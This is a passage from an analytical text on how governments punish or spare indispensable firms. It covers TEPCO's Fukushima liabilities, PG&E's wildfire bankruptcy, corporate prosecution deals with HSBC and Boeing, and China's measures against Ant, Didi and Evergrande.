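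| Decontamination | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Hoped-for profit on the state's TEPCO shares |
| Storing contaminated soil | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | Taxpayers |
| Decommissioning the reactors | 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | TEPCO |
| Total | 11.0 | 21.5 | 23.4 | |

The other power companies, which had no part in the accident, can recover much of their levy through electricity bills, so households in Osaka are helping to pay for a disaster at a Tokyo company's plant. In 2016 the government also decided to collect ¥2.4 trillion of the compensation from electricity customers across the country, through grid charges over 40 years.

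### What TEPCO's owners and managers lost

In July 2012 the compensation body paid ¥1 trillion for new TEPCO shares that carried just over half the votes. This nationalized the company, but the existing shareholders kept all of their roughly 1.6 billion ordinary shares. The share price had fallen more than 90%, from above ¥2,000 just before the accident to below ¥200 by mid-2012. TEPCO has paid no dividend on those shares since.

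The body can exchange its holding for at least 3.3 billion ordinary shares, which would leave the old shareholders with at most a third of the company. To make the ¥4 trillion profit that the government wants for decontamination, the body would have to sell 3.3 billion shares for ¥5 trillion, or about ¥1,500 each. The share price stayed well below that through 2025. The plan gives the state a financial reason to want a high share price, and a bankruptcy that wiped out TEPCO's owners would now wipe out the state's investment too.

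TEPCO's president resigned in 2011 and its chairman left the next year. Prosecutors decided not to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel overruled them. Three former executives went on trial for negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who died after the evacuation. TEPCO had received an estimate in 2008 that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the plant. The judges acquitted all three in 2019 because they did not think the estimate reliable enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant down. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive.

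A group of shareholders had meanwhile sued former executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion, far more than they could pay. A higher court reversed the award in June 2025, again because it thought the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty. The executives lost their posts and reputations, but so far none has gone to prison or had to pay the damages.

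### TEPCO in 2026

TEPCO's best hope of earning more was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. Regulators had barred the company from running it from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures. In January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at the plant, the first it had operated since the accident. The company expects a reactor to add about ¥100 billion a year to its profits. It needs around ¥500 billion a year for compensation and decommissioning, according to Jiji Press's *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026), so one reactor would cover about a fifth of that.

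The same December report describes a plan to put TEPCO's non-nuclear businesses into a separate holding company and let outsiders buy more than half of it. The government might get a "golden share", which would let it veto major decisions such as asset sales. TEPCO wants to invest about ¥10 trillion by fiscal 2035, partly to attract data centres. FACTA's *東電「外部資本注入」／ろくな実績なき「横尾敬介新会長」抜擢の怪* (2026) describes TEPCO as effectively bankrupt since the accident and names the five possible partners: SoftBank, Japan Industrial Partners, KKR, Blackstone and an investment firm linked to BlackRock.

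Britain also separated a good business from old liabilities at Rolls-Royce in 1971, as the United States did at General Motors in 2009. Those businesses left most of the old debts behind, but TEPCO must still pay for Fukushima out of its profits every year. If outsiders take half of the non-nuclear profits, either their investment must make the business much more profitable or someone else will have to pay more for Fukushima. The golden share would help the government keep the electricity flowing but would not solve this problem.

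### The Camp Fire

On November 8, 2018, a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission line that was almost a century old. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and burned down almost 14,000 homes in the Paradise area, according to KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire*. California's courts make a utility pay for property damage that its equipment causes, even if the utility was not careless. PG&E estimated that the fires of 2017 and 2018 together could cost it more than $30 billion.

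In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. Fortune (2020) reported that California law allowed a fine of only $10,000 for each death. The fines and state fees came to about $3.5 million, and PG&E also paid $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation. According to Courthouse News, the judge thought a person would face about 90 years in prison for the same crimes, but because a corporation can't be imprisoned, the maximum fine was his only option.

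A small company would have faced the same maximum fine, so the trivial amount is poor evidence that California protected PG&E. It suggests instead that the legislature had never planned for a company that could kill so many people. PG&E promised fire victims $13.5 billion, almost 4,000 times the fine, so the claims for damages were the real threat to its owners.

### A bankruptcy that left the owners in place

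PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and emerged on July 1, 2020. It supplied power throughout, as it had during its earlier bankruptcy from 2001 to 2004. Penn Central had similarly kept its trains running while bankrupt in the 1970s. PG&E also replaced its chief executive and most of its directors.

In an American bankruptcy, shareholders normally keep something only if the creditors get everything they are owed or agree to less. PG&E's bondholders proposed a plan under which they and the fire victims would own nearly all of the company and the old shareholders would get almost nothing. The judge allowed this plan to compete with PG&E's. The shareholders' side won by matching the bondholders' offer of $13.5 billion to the victims and then settling with the bondholders. PG&E could therefore have had new owners without a blackout or a state purchase of the company.

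Insurers, who had already paid many of the victims, settled for $11 billion in cash. The victims' trust was to get $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, and received about 22% of the company. The shares traded at around $9 when PG&E left bankruptcy, so its stake was worth about $4.3 billion instead of the intended $6.75 billion. The trust sold its shares gradually as the price recovered. Until it had sold them, people who had lost their homes in fires PG&E caused needed the company to be profitable, which gave the state another reason not to punish its owners.

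Victims have still received roughly 30% less than they lost, according to FireRescue1's *Calif. governor signs bill ordering study on compensating PG&E wildfire victims* (2026). If $13.5 billion covers 70% of the claims, they total about $19 billion and the gap is nearly $6 billion.

PG&E's existing shareholders kept about a quarter of the company after it issued new shares. Their stake fell from around $25 billion just before the Camp Fire to $5 billion when the bankruptcy ended, a loss of about four-fifths, but the remaining $5 billion would have covered most of the shortfall in victims' compensation. The comparison is rough because nobody knew the final total of the claims when the parties settled. Many of the people who owned PG&E at the time of the fire sold their shares during the bankruptcy, some of them to hedge funds that bought at very low prices. Letting shareholders keep a stake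 benefited those funds more than the original owners.

### The wildfire fund

In July 2019 California created a fund of about $21 billion to pay for future fires that the state's three large private utilities cause. Half the money comes from the utilities' shareholders and half from their customers, through a charge on bills. A utility has to repay what the fund spends on its fire only if it acted unreasonably, and then normally only up to 20% of the money that shareholders have invested in its grid.

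If shareholders have $15 billion in a utility's grid and a fire costs the fund $10 billion, they must repay only $3 billion, even if the utility was careless. The fund bears the other $7 billion. The limit does not apply if the utility consciously disregarded safety. The limit protects shareholders more directly than anything else in either company's case, although they pay for half of the fund in advance.

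To join the fund, PG&E had to get its bankruptcy plan approved by June 30, 2020. The deadline pressured everyone, including the victims, to accept the plan closest to completion.

In January 2025 the Eaton Fire destroyed thousands of buildings near Los Angeles. Investigators suspected equipment belonging to Southern California Edison, the state's other very large electricity company, and claims from this one fire could have emptied the fund. In September 2025 the state agreed to add $18 billion to it, again half from customers and half from shareholders.

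### The takeover law California has not used

During the bankruptcy, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, threatened to take over PG&E unless it agreed to his safety demands, Greentech Media reported. The state could also have blocked the company's plan for leaving bankruptcy, but that would have endangered payments to victims.

The California Legislature's *Golden State Energy Act* (2020) lets the state create a non-profit company, Golden State Energy, to buy PG&E against its owners' will. Newsom signed it on June 30, the day before PG&E's bankruptcy ended. The state's utility regulator must first complete its enforcement procedure and decide that PG&E should lose its licence. A court then estimates fair compensation, and the non-profit can take possession once it deposits the money. It must also take on PG&E's union contracts and pension obligations. The regulator can instead ask a court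 to appoint a receiver to run the company.

The enforcement procedure has six steps, and PG&E has never gone past the first. The regulator placed it in that step in 2021 for neglecting to clear trees around its most dangerous power lines, and removed it the following year. The senator who wrote the act hoped the state would never need it, according to Utility Dive. IBEW Local 1245 (2020), the union that represents many PG&E workers, said that never needing the act was its "most urgent desire". The union's opposition to a new owner matters because that owner would need its members to run the grid.

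The act is a weak punishment because the owners would lose control but be paid roughly what the company was worth. Compensating them also makes a takeover expensive. The non-profit could borrow the money, but the act does not make the state responsible for its debts, so lenders would have to rely on PG&E's future income. Future fires would reduce that income, since California's strict rule on fire damage also applies to public utilities. Nanavati (2023), in *LAFCo Study Proposal*, argues for a takeover but calls the act's design "extremely skeletal" and leaves open how a public bank could cover the cost of those fires.

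Supporters of public ownership cite PG&E's high bills. City of Berkeley (2025) reported that PG&E's residential rates had risen more than 118% since 2014, and that California's publicly owned utilities charge less than half as much on average as private ones. The difference probably exaggerates what a takeover would save, because many public utilities serve cities, while PG&E also has to maintain long lines through dry forests. A new owner would inherit those lines and PG&E's debts.

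### Who would have paid if the owners had not

Neither Japan nor California needed the old shareholders to keep the electricity on. The other reasons for sparing them differ in strength. The claims of banks and bondholders were an important reason in Japan, but in California the bondholders were trying to remove the owners. The price of a public purchase helps explain why California has not taken over PG&E since 2020, but not why the old shareholders survived the bankruptcy, because the rival plan used private money. The state's fear of becoming liable was a stronger reason in Japan than in California, where a takeover would create much of that liability by making the public the owner.

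The best argument for treating a utility's owners gently is that harsh treatment can raise customers' bills, and Newsom relied on it in 2026. A utility constantly needs new money for its grid, and investors who fear fire claims demand higher returns. For every $10 billion PG&E raises, an extra percentage point of return costs $100 million a year, or about $6 for each person it serves. That amount is modest at first but grows each time the company raises more.

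Newsom proposed limiting some victims' claims and stopping insurers from suing utilities to recover what they had paid policyholders. Critics such as Baratta (2026), in *Wildfire Survivors Push Back Against Newsom-Led Utility Bailout*, called the plan a bailout. It would have moved part of the cost of a fire from the utility's shareholders to victims and insurers, without using taxpayers' money. Insurers warned that they would then have to charge homeowners more, so many people with lower electricity bills would have paid more for insurance.

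In late August Newsom and legislative leaders agreed on a compromise that left the claims of victims and insurers mostly intact. PG&E's shares fell by 20% on August 31. The next day the state Assembly adjourned without a vote and the shares rose by 6%, according to Claims Journal's *California Lawmakers Adjourn Without Voting on Wildfire Bill* (2026), perhaps because investors hoped for a better deal later. The shares were still about 15% below their price before the fall. Lost Coast Outpost's *Wildfire Liability Bill Dies Without a Vote on Final Day of Session* (2026) reported that the heads of PG&E and Edison warned legislators that utilities had lost $20 billion in market value within days. Assembly member John Harabedian called the market's reaction "hysteria".

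PG&E then postponed about $2 billion of investment planned for 2027, according to *PG&E to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse* (Vacar and Rasmus, 2026). This looks much like Lindblom's "automatic punishing recoil", which nobody has to organize. But PG&E also had an interest in showing legislators the consequences of their refusal. Its chief executive, Patti Poppe, said in October that inaction would get "increasingly expensive for our customers", according to *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says* (DiGangi, 2026).

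The legislature had refused, at least for the moment, to protect the owners further. In October Newsom signed a law that orders regulators to recommend by 2028 how utilities could make up the earlier victims' losses. Some people expected him to call a special session before he left office in January 2027 (Walters, 2026, *Despite lame duck status, Newsom could take a final shot*). By early November PG&E was lobbying state senators for a new limit on how much shareholders would have to pay, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by Court (2026, *LA Times Reports PG&E and Edison Have Secret Thanksgiving Surprise*).

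## 2012–2026: prosecuting indispensable firms, from HSBC to Boeing

PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter in 2020, but it received little more than a small fine and continued to deliver electricity. A convicted auditor, bank or military supplier can also lose the licence or contracts it needs to stay in business, so prosecutors hesitate to charge one.

### Why prosecutors remember Arthur Andersen

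In the autumn of 2001, staff at Arthur Andersen, one of the five big international accounting firms, shredded many documents about Enron, an energy-trading company whose accounts the firm had approved. Prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002. A convicted firm could not audit companies listed on the American stock market, and many clients left before the trial. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August it had given up auditing listed companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States.

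The sentence was only a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

Andersen was unusually fragile because an auditor has little to sell except its reputation. It was also replaceable, and the other four big firms took over its clients and many of its staff within months. But its collapse left only four big audit firms. When prosecutors caught one of them, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they settled in 2005 for $456 million and did not seek a conviction.

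Other industries face similar rules. If a court convicts a bank of money laundering, the bank's regulator must start proceedings that can revoke its charter. A drug company convicted of defrauding public health insurance can no longer sell to it, and a convicted military supplier risks being barred from government contracts.

As with Halden Grid, a small risk of collapse can outweigh the benefit of a conviction. If convicting a bank would prevent $5 billion of harm but its collapse would cost $400 billion, the conviction is worthwhile only if the chance that it causes the collapse is below 1.25%. A prosecutor can't tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk. But the bank's regulator can remove much of the risk by deciding in advance to let the bank keep its licence.

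### How a deferred prosecution agreement works

A deferred prosecution agreement lets prosecutors punish a firm without convicting it. It usually goes through five steps:

1. The firm learns of the investigation, hires lawyers to question its own staff, and gives prosecutors the results in the hope of better terms.
2. The two sides negotiate a statement of facts, a payment and a list of reforms. They sometimes add an outside monitor, whom the firm pays.
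3. Prosecutors file a charge and the agreement in court together. The firm admits the facts, and the judge suspends the deadline for a trial.
4. For about three years the firm reports on its reforms, and prosecutors decide whether it is keeping its promises.
5. If it has kept them, prosecutors ask the judge to dismiss the charge. If not, they can take the firm to trial and use its own admission as evidence.

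In a non-prosecution agreement, the firm makes similar promises, but no charge is pending in court while it fulfills them, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Consolidated Reply in Support of Its Rule 48(a) Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

Judges have little influence over deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements. Federal appeals courts ruled in 2016 and 2017 that a judge may not reject a deferred prosecution agreement for being too lenient. A firm's main reason to comply is therefore the threat of prosecution if it breaks the agreement, and prosecutors have seldom carried out that threat. One exception was the Swiss bank UBS, which had to plead guilty in 2015 to rigging interest rates after prosecutors decided it had broken a 2012 non-prosecution agreement.

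### HSBC and the British warnings

HSBC was highly profitable in 2012, so it is a better test of state power than the bankrupt banks of 2008. It admitted failing to check huge flows of money from Mexico. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through it, some of them bringing cash to Mexican branches in boxes made to fit through the tellers' windows. The bank had also hidden about $660 million of payments involving Iran, Sudan and other countries under American sanctions.

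In December 2012 HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement over money laundering, accepted a monitor and paid $1.92 billion, about five weeks of its profit before tax. Prosecutors charged none of its executives. Three months later Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute.

In July 2016 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published *Too Big to Jail*, a report on the case based largely on Treasury records. It found that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecuting HSBC but senior officials had overruled it. On September 10, 2012, Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had written to Ben Bernanke at the Federal Reserve that charging the bank could damage financial stability, particularly in Europe and Asia. Britain's financial regulator had also intervened.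 The report concluded that Holder had misled Congress about the department's reasons.

Opposition-party staff wrote the account in an election year, but the letter and the internal recommendation are solid evidence that officials heard the warnings before they decided, though not that the warnings changed their minds. American officials had their own reason to worry, because a money-laundering conviction would have put HSBC's American charter in doubt. Whether they acted on the warnings or on that worry, they were protecting the bank because of the harm its failure might do. That doesn't explain why they didn't prosecute its managers, since HSBC could have replaced any of them.

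### Whether large firms get gentler treatment

The law professor Brandon Garrett collected federal cases against companies from 2001 to 2012 for his book, also called *Too Big to Jail* (2014). More than half of the firms that received deferred or non-prosecution agreements were publicly listed, compared with about 6% of convicted firms. Prosecutors charged no individual employees in about two-thirds of the agreements. The US Sentencing Commission keeps records of convicted organizations but not of these agreements. It reported in 2022 that about 70% of the organizations sentenced since 1992 had fewer than 50 employees.

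Large firms clearly get different treatment, but these figures don't show that they get it because the state depends on them. In a company with ten employees, the owner has often committed the crime personally, so convicting the company punishes the right person. A large company can dismiss the culprits and, as in debarment cases, can better afford to show that it has reformed. Many of the firms with agreements also made things the state could easily have bought elsewhere.

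Leniency may encourage further offences. The Justice Department said in 2022 that 10–20% of its major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had already reached one. But large companies have more employees who might break the law, so some repeat offences are likely even if the penalties work.

The fear of another Andersen seems exaggerated. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the lawyer Gabriel Markoff reported finding no listed company that a conviction had destroyed between 2001 and 2010. Prosecutors may have offered agreements to the most fragile firms, so his result doesn't prove that every firm would survive a conviction. Large banks soon provided better evidence.

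| Bank | Offence | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2012 | Weak laundering controls; sanctions | Deferred prosecution agreement | $1.9 billion |
| Credit Suisse, 2014 | Helping Americans evade tax | Guilty plea | $2.6 billion |
| BNP Paribas, 2014 | Sanctions | Guilty plea | $8.9 billion |
| Citicorp, JPMorgan, Barclays and RBS, 2015 | Rigging currency prices | Guilty pleas | $2.5 billion in criminal fines |
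| TD Bank, 2024 | Weak laundering controls; money laundering | Guilty plea | $3.1 billion |

None of these banks failed because of its plea, though Credit Suisse collapsed nine years later for other reasons. French leaders lobbied for BNP Paribas much as Osborne had for HSBC, and President François Hollande raised the case with Barack Obama, who declined to intervene. New York's bank regulator let BNP keep its licence but barred some of its offices from handling certain dollar payments for a year. TD Bank, whose offence was similar to HSBC's, also kept its charter, but a regulator capped the size of its American retail business. The cap hurt the bank's owners without interrupting service to customers.

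The banks survived partly because regulators had agreed to spare them the worst consequences of conviction. The Labor Department, for example, let their pension managers keep an important legal privilege that such managers normally lose when their parent company is convicted. Prosecutors can therefore convict an indispensable firm, but the conviction adds little to the fine if other agencies waive all its usual consequences.

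### Boeing's first agreement

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about the software.

On January 7, 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with it the same day. Boeing admitted that its employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the air safety regulator, about MCAS while the agency was deciding how much training pilots would need, so the charge was fraud rather than manslaughter. The settlement totaled $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion of it was compensation for airlines and $500 million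 was for the victims' families (Shepardson, Johnson and Rucinski, *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe*). The fine was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

The families learned of the agreement only afterwards. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the department had told a representative of some of the families a year earlier that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The ruling also says the department later apologized for this. The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled in 2023 that prosecutors had violated the families' right to be consulted but that he had no power to change the agreement's terms.

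Prosecutors charged only one individual, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. He argued that he was a scapegoat for much wider failures at Boeing.

### The plea deal that a judge rejected

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. In May the Department of Justice (2024) notified the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a programme that could prevent and detect fraud. The accident itself was not the breach, although lawyers for the families argued that it had forced prosecutors to act.

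In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and serve probation under an outside monitor. The Department of Justice said the compliance spending was about 75% more per year than Boeing had planned. According to Fortune's *Boeing's guilty plea to criminal charge* (2024), the plea put Boeing's military contracts at risk, and its defence division brought in about a third of its revenue, so the company was already discussing the contracts with the Pentagon. Erin Applebaum, a lawyer for some of the families, expected the government to grant waivers on national security grounds and told Legal Dive that she supported this. Boeing's shares rose by about 0.5% that day.

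O'Connor rejected the deal in December. In his *Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2024), he objected to a clause that committed the department to "diversity and inclusion" in choosing the monitor, because he thought it would lead officials to consider race. He also thought the deal shut out the court. Prosecutors would choose the monitor, Boeing could veto one of six candidates, and the company could ignore the monitor's advice without violating its probation. Since prosecutors had already supervised Boeing for three years without success, he wanted the court to have a role.

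### How the case ended

On May 29, 2025, the government that had taken office in January signed a two-year non-prosecution agreement with Boeing, an approach that needed much less from the judge, and asked him to dismiss the charge. Boeing again admitted the conspiracy. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, wrote that such an agreement is "as good as it gets" for a company unless prosecutors drop the matter.

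The department valued the deal at more than $1.1 billion.

| Part of the 2025 agreement | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining fine | $243.6 million | The Treasury |
| Second fund for the victims' families | $444.5 million | About $1.3 million for each person killed |
| Compliance, quality and safety | $455 million | Boeing itself |

About 40% of the money thus stays inside the company. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) also counts spending since July 2024, ten months before the signing. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant in place of the monitor. The department's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025) justified this by citing Boeing's progress and the FAA's closer supervision, including full-time inspectors at each major factory.

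Relatives of more than 110 victims supported the deal, did not oppose it, or preferred some settlement to a trial, and many were exhausted by the case. But relatives of 29 victims formally objected.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, but in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) he agreed with much of the objectors' argument. He wrote that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed for passengers' safety. He called the department's worry about losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the crime. But a judge can refuse prosecutors' request to drop a charge only if they acted in bad faith, for example because of a bribe, and he found no sign of that.

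Some of the families appealed. On March 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had consulted them sufficiently and that it had no jurisdiction to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest. It also refused to consider their complaint about the 2021 agreement, because that agreement had stopped binding anyone once Boeing broke it. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, criticized the outcome in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) and called the non-prosecution plan "ill-conceived". The court refused a rehearing on May 22 and its ruling took effect on June 18, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The department's record of the case, updated in late July, lists no appeal to the Supreme Court, the families' only remaining option.

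### What Boeing lost outside the criminal case

The FAA hurt Boeing's owners far more than the prosecutors did. It grounded the 737 MAX, the company's best-selling aircraft, for 20 months from March 2019. After the door panel blew out, it capped production of the MAX at 38 a month and didn't raise the limit to 42 until October 2025.

Boeing lost about $36 billion between 2019 and 2024, more than 70 times the two criminal fines combined. It stopped paying dividends on its common stock in 2020 and sold more than $20 billion of new shares in 2024, which shrank the existing owners' stake. By the end of that year the share price had fallen almost 60% from its level before the second crash, while the American stock market had roughly doubled. The pandemic, a long strike and badly priced military contracts caused much of these losses, so they don't show how heavily Boeing was punished.

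Two chief executives also left. The board dismissed Dennis Muilenburg in December 2019, though he kept about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. His successor, Dave Calhoun, stepped down in August 2024 after the door-panel accident. Neither departure stopped production; the grounding and a machinists' strike caused the two long stoppages at Boeing's factories in those years.

Private lawsuits have had mixed results. A federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of one passenger on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. That was over 20 times each victim's share of the second fund. Suits against the company's leaders and suits by investors have done worse. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reported that a Delaware court dismissed a case seeking to hold directors and officers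 responsible for the failures behind the door-panel accident. Investors who accused Boeing of hiding safety problems lost permission to sue as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

The federal government kept buying from Boeing throughout the prosecution. On March 21, 2025, President Trump announced that Boeing would build the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter, under a development contract worth more than $20 billion. The company still faced the criminal charge, and four days later Judge O'Connor set a trial date.

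### What its importance explains

Boeing's importance is the best explanation for the contracts. Boeing had admitted to fraud against a federal agency, which is enough evidence for a suspension. The Air Force had suspended three of its units in 2003, when Lockheed Martin could take over their launches. For the new fighter, Lockheed was the only other bidder left. The Air Force said Boeing had made the better offer, but choosing Lockheed would have left the country close to having a single maker of advanced fighters.

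Boeing's importance explains much less about the prosecution. The 2021 agreement resembled those many replaceable companies had received. Prosecutors demanded a guilty plea in 2024, when the Pentagon needed Boeing just as much as it did in 2025. But by the following May, a judge had rejected the plea deal and a new administration had come to power. On May 12, 2025, less than three weeks before the 2025 agreement, the department had also issued new guidance on when a company needs a monitor.

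The FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX is stronger evidence that a state can discipline a firm it depends on. About 390 of the planes were in service worldwide at the time, a small share of airlines' fleets, so passengers could mostly take other planes. Grounding every older 737 as well would have stranded millions of passengers. Airlines that wanted to leave Boeing had only Airbus to turn to, and Airbus had years of unfilled orders. This protected Boeing's owners from losing customers, whatever prosecutors decided.

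## 2020–2026: China disciplines Ant, Didi and its property developers

The American government kept buying from Boeing while it prosecuted the company. From 2020, China's government treated some of its largest private firms more harshly. It stopped Ant's share sale, which would have been the world's biggest, had Didi, the main ride-hailing app, removed from app stores, and limited how much property developers could borrow. None of the owners had a realistic chance of blocking these measures in court.

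### Ant and Jack Ma

Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay, which about a billion people use. Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020, at a valuation of roughly $310 billion. That would have made it worth more than any of China's four big state banks, according to *China's markets welcome homegrown tech* (McGregor, 2020). Twelve days before the listing, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of a "pawnshop" mentality and regulators of holding back innovation.

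Regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives on November 2, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day. The exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the summons and a "change in the regulatory environment" as reasons Ant might no longer qualify to list.

Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of its lending on its own books, with banks and other investors supplying the rest. If a borrower failed to repay 100 yuan, Ant lost about 2 yuan, though it had chosen the borrower and earned a fee. New draft rules would have made online lenders provide a much larger share, as BOFIT (2020), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, explained. The proposed minimum was 30% of any loan made jointly with a bank. This would have reduced moral hazard, but it would also have slowed Ant's growth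 and lowered its value. Regulators therefore had a good reason to act, although the timing suggests that Ma's speech mattered too.

In April 2021 the central bank told Ant to become a financial holding company under its supervision and to separate its lending from its payments. State-owned investors bought stakes in the new lending business. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. That July regulators fined the group 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million), which Fortune (2023) took as a sign that the campaign against technology firms was ending.

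The fine was the smallest part of the owners' losses. A day after it was imposed, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, around $230 billion less than in 2020. The punishment does not explain the whole drop, because the shares had never traded at the higher price and Chinese technology stocks had fallen generally. Ma and the other owners kept their shares, but the state had taken away Ma's control and some of Ant's future profits. Customers continued to use Alipay as before.

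### Didi

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on June 30, 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, announced a security review and barred Didi from signing up new users. On July 4 it ordered app stores to remove the app. Within a month of the listing, Didi's shares had fallen 43%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Investment Warning for Chinese Platform Companies*.

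People who already had the app could still book rides, so the order didn't strand passengers or put drivers out of work overnight. But Didi could not replace the customers who left, and competitors advertised heavily to win them. The cost to Didi's owners therefore grew as long as the order lasted.

Didi's shareholders voted in May 2022 to leave the New York exchange. By the time trading there ended in June, the shares had fallen from $14 to $2.29. In July the regulator fined the company 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for collecting data illegally and endangering national security. The fine was more than 4% of Didi's annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). The regulator also fined the chief executive and the president 1 million yuan (about $148,000) each, but they kept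 their jobs. IAPP (2022), an association of privacy professionals, cited a report that Didi's apps would return to app stores if it paid the fine. They returned in January 2023, after 18 months.

Neither Ant nor Didi was fully indispensable, since Tencent ran a rival payment system and several other companies offered rides. But Ant's payment system, Alipay, was too widely used for the state to shut it down suddenly. Regulators punished both firms in ways that let existing customers keep using their services, so it mattered less whether a competitor could replace them.

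### The three red lines

Chinese developers usually sold flats before building them. They used the buyers' money, along with loans, to buy land and start the next project. In August 2020 regulators set three debt limits for a dozen large developers, known as the "three red lines".

Suppose a developer has assets of 100, including 8 in cash. It owes 40 to lenders, 16 of it due within a year, and 15 to suppliers and others. Buyers have paid 25 for flats it hasn't delivered. That leaves 20 of equity.

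| Ratio | Limit | Example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Liabilities to assets, both without buyers' advance payments | At most 70% | 55 ÷ 75 = 73% |
| Debt minus cash, compared with equity | At most 100% | 32 ÷ 20 = 160% |
| Cash compared with debt due within a year | At least 1 | 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 |

Developers could increase their debt by up to 15% a year if they broke none of the three limits, 10% if they broke one, 5% if they broke two and not at all if they broke all three.

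Developers could meet some of the limits without reducing what they owed. If this developer sells unbuilt flats worth another 10 and uses the money to repay short-term loans, the first ratio falls to 45 ÷ 65, or 69%, and the third rises to 8 ÷ 6, or 1.3. It now passes two of the three tests but owes as much as before, with more of it owed to families waiting for homes.

### Evergrande

Evergrande, for a time the country's biggest developer by sales, broke all three limits. It could no longer borrow enough to repay its loans, and it defaulted in late 2021 with liabilities of more than $300 billion. A Hong Kong court ordered its liquidation in January 2024, and the Hong Kong exchange removed its shares in August 2025. By then the liquidators had received claims of about $45 billion and raised about $255 million from selling assets, or roughly half a cent for each dollar claimed.

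In August 2026 a court sentenced Evergrande's founder, Hui Ka Yan, to life in prison for fraud and other crimes, and confiscated all his personal property. It also sentenced 56 other people, according to The Straits Times' *China Evergrande founder sentenced to life in prison for 'heinous crime'* (2026). The court fined Evergrande and its main Chinese subsidiary a total of nearly 16 billion yuan. The fines could hardly hurt the shareholders, who had already lost everything, but the confiscation mattered more because Hui had received more than $7 billion in dividends over a decade. The Wall Street executives who lost their jobs in 2008 kept their earlier pay, though no court had convicted them of fraud.

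### Buyers before owners

When Evergrande ran short of money, local governments concentrated on getting its pre-sold homes finished. Buyers' payments were supposed to stay in supervised accounts and pay for construction in stages. From the summer of 2021, city officials tightened control of these accounts so Evergrande could not use the money to pay lenders or start projects elsewhere.

This protected buyers in cities where money was left, but a developer could then have cash in one city and default in another. Work still stopped at many sites. In the summer of 2022, buyers at more than 300 projects threatened to stop paying their mortgages, which alarmed the banks and the government. State banks then offered 200 billion yuan of special loans for unfinished homes. In 2023 the Supreme People's Court ruled that people who had bought a home to live in ranked ahead of builders and banks with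 claims on the same property. The housing ministry said in October 2025 that developers and local governments had delivered more than 7.5 million delayed homes.

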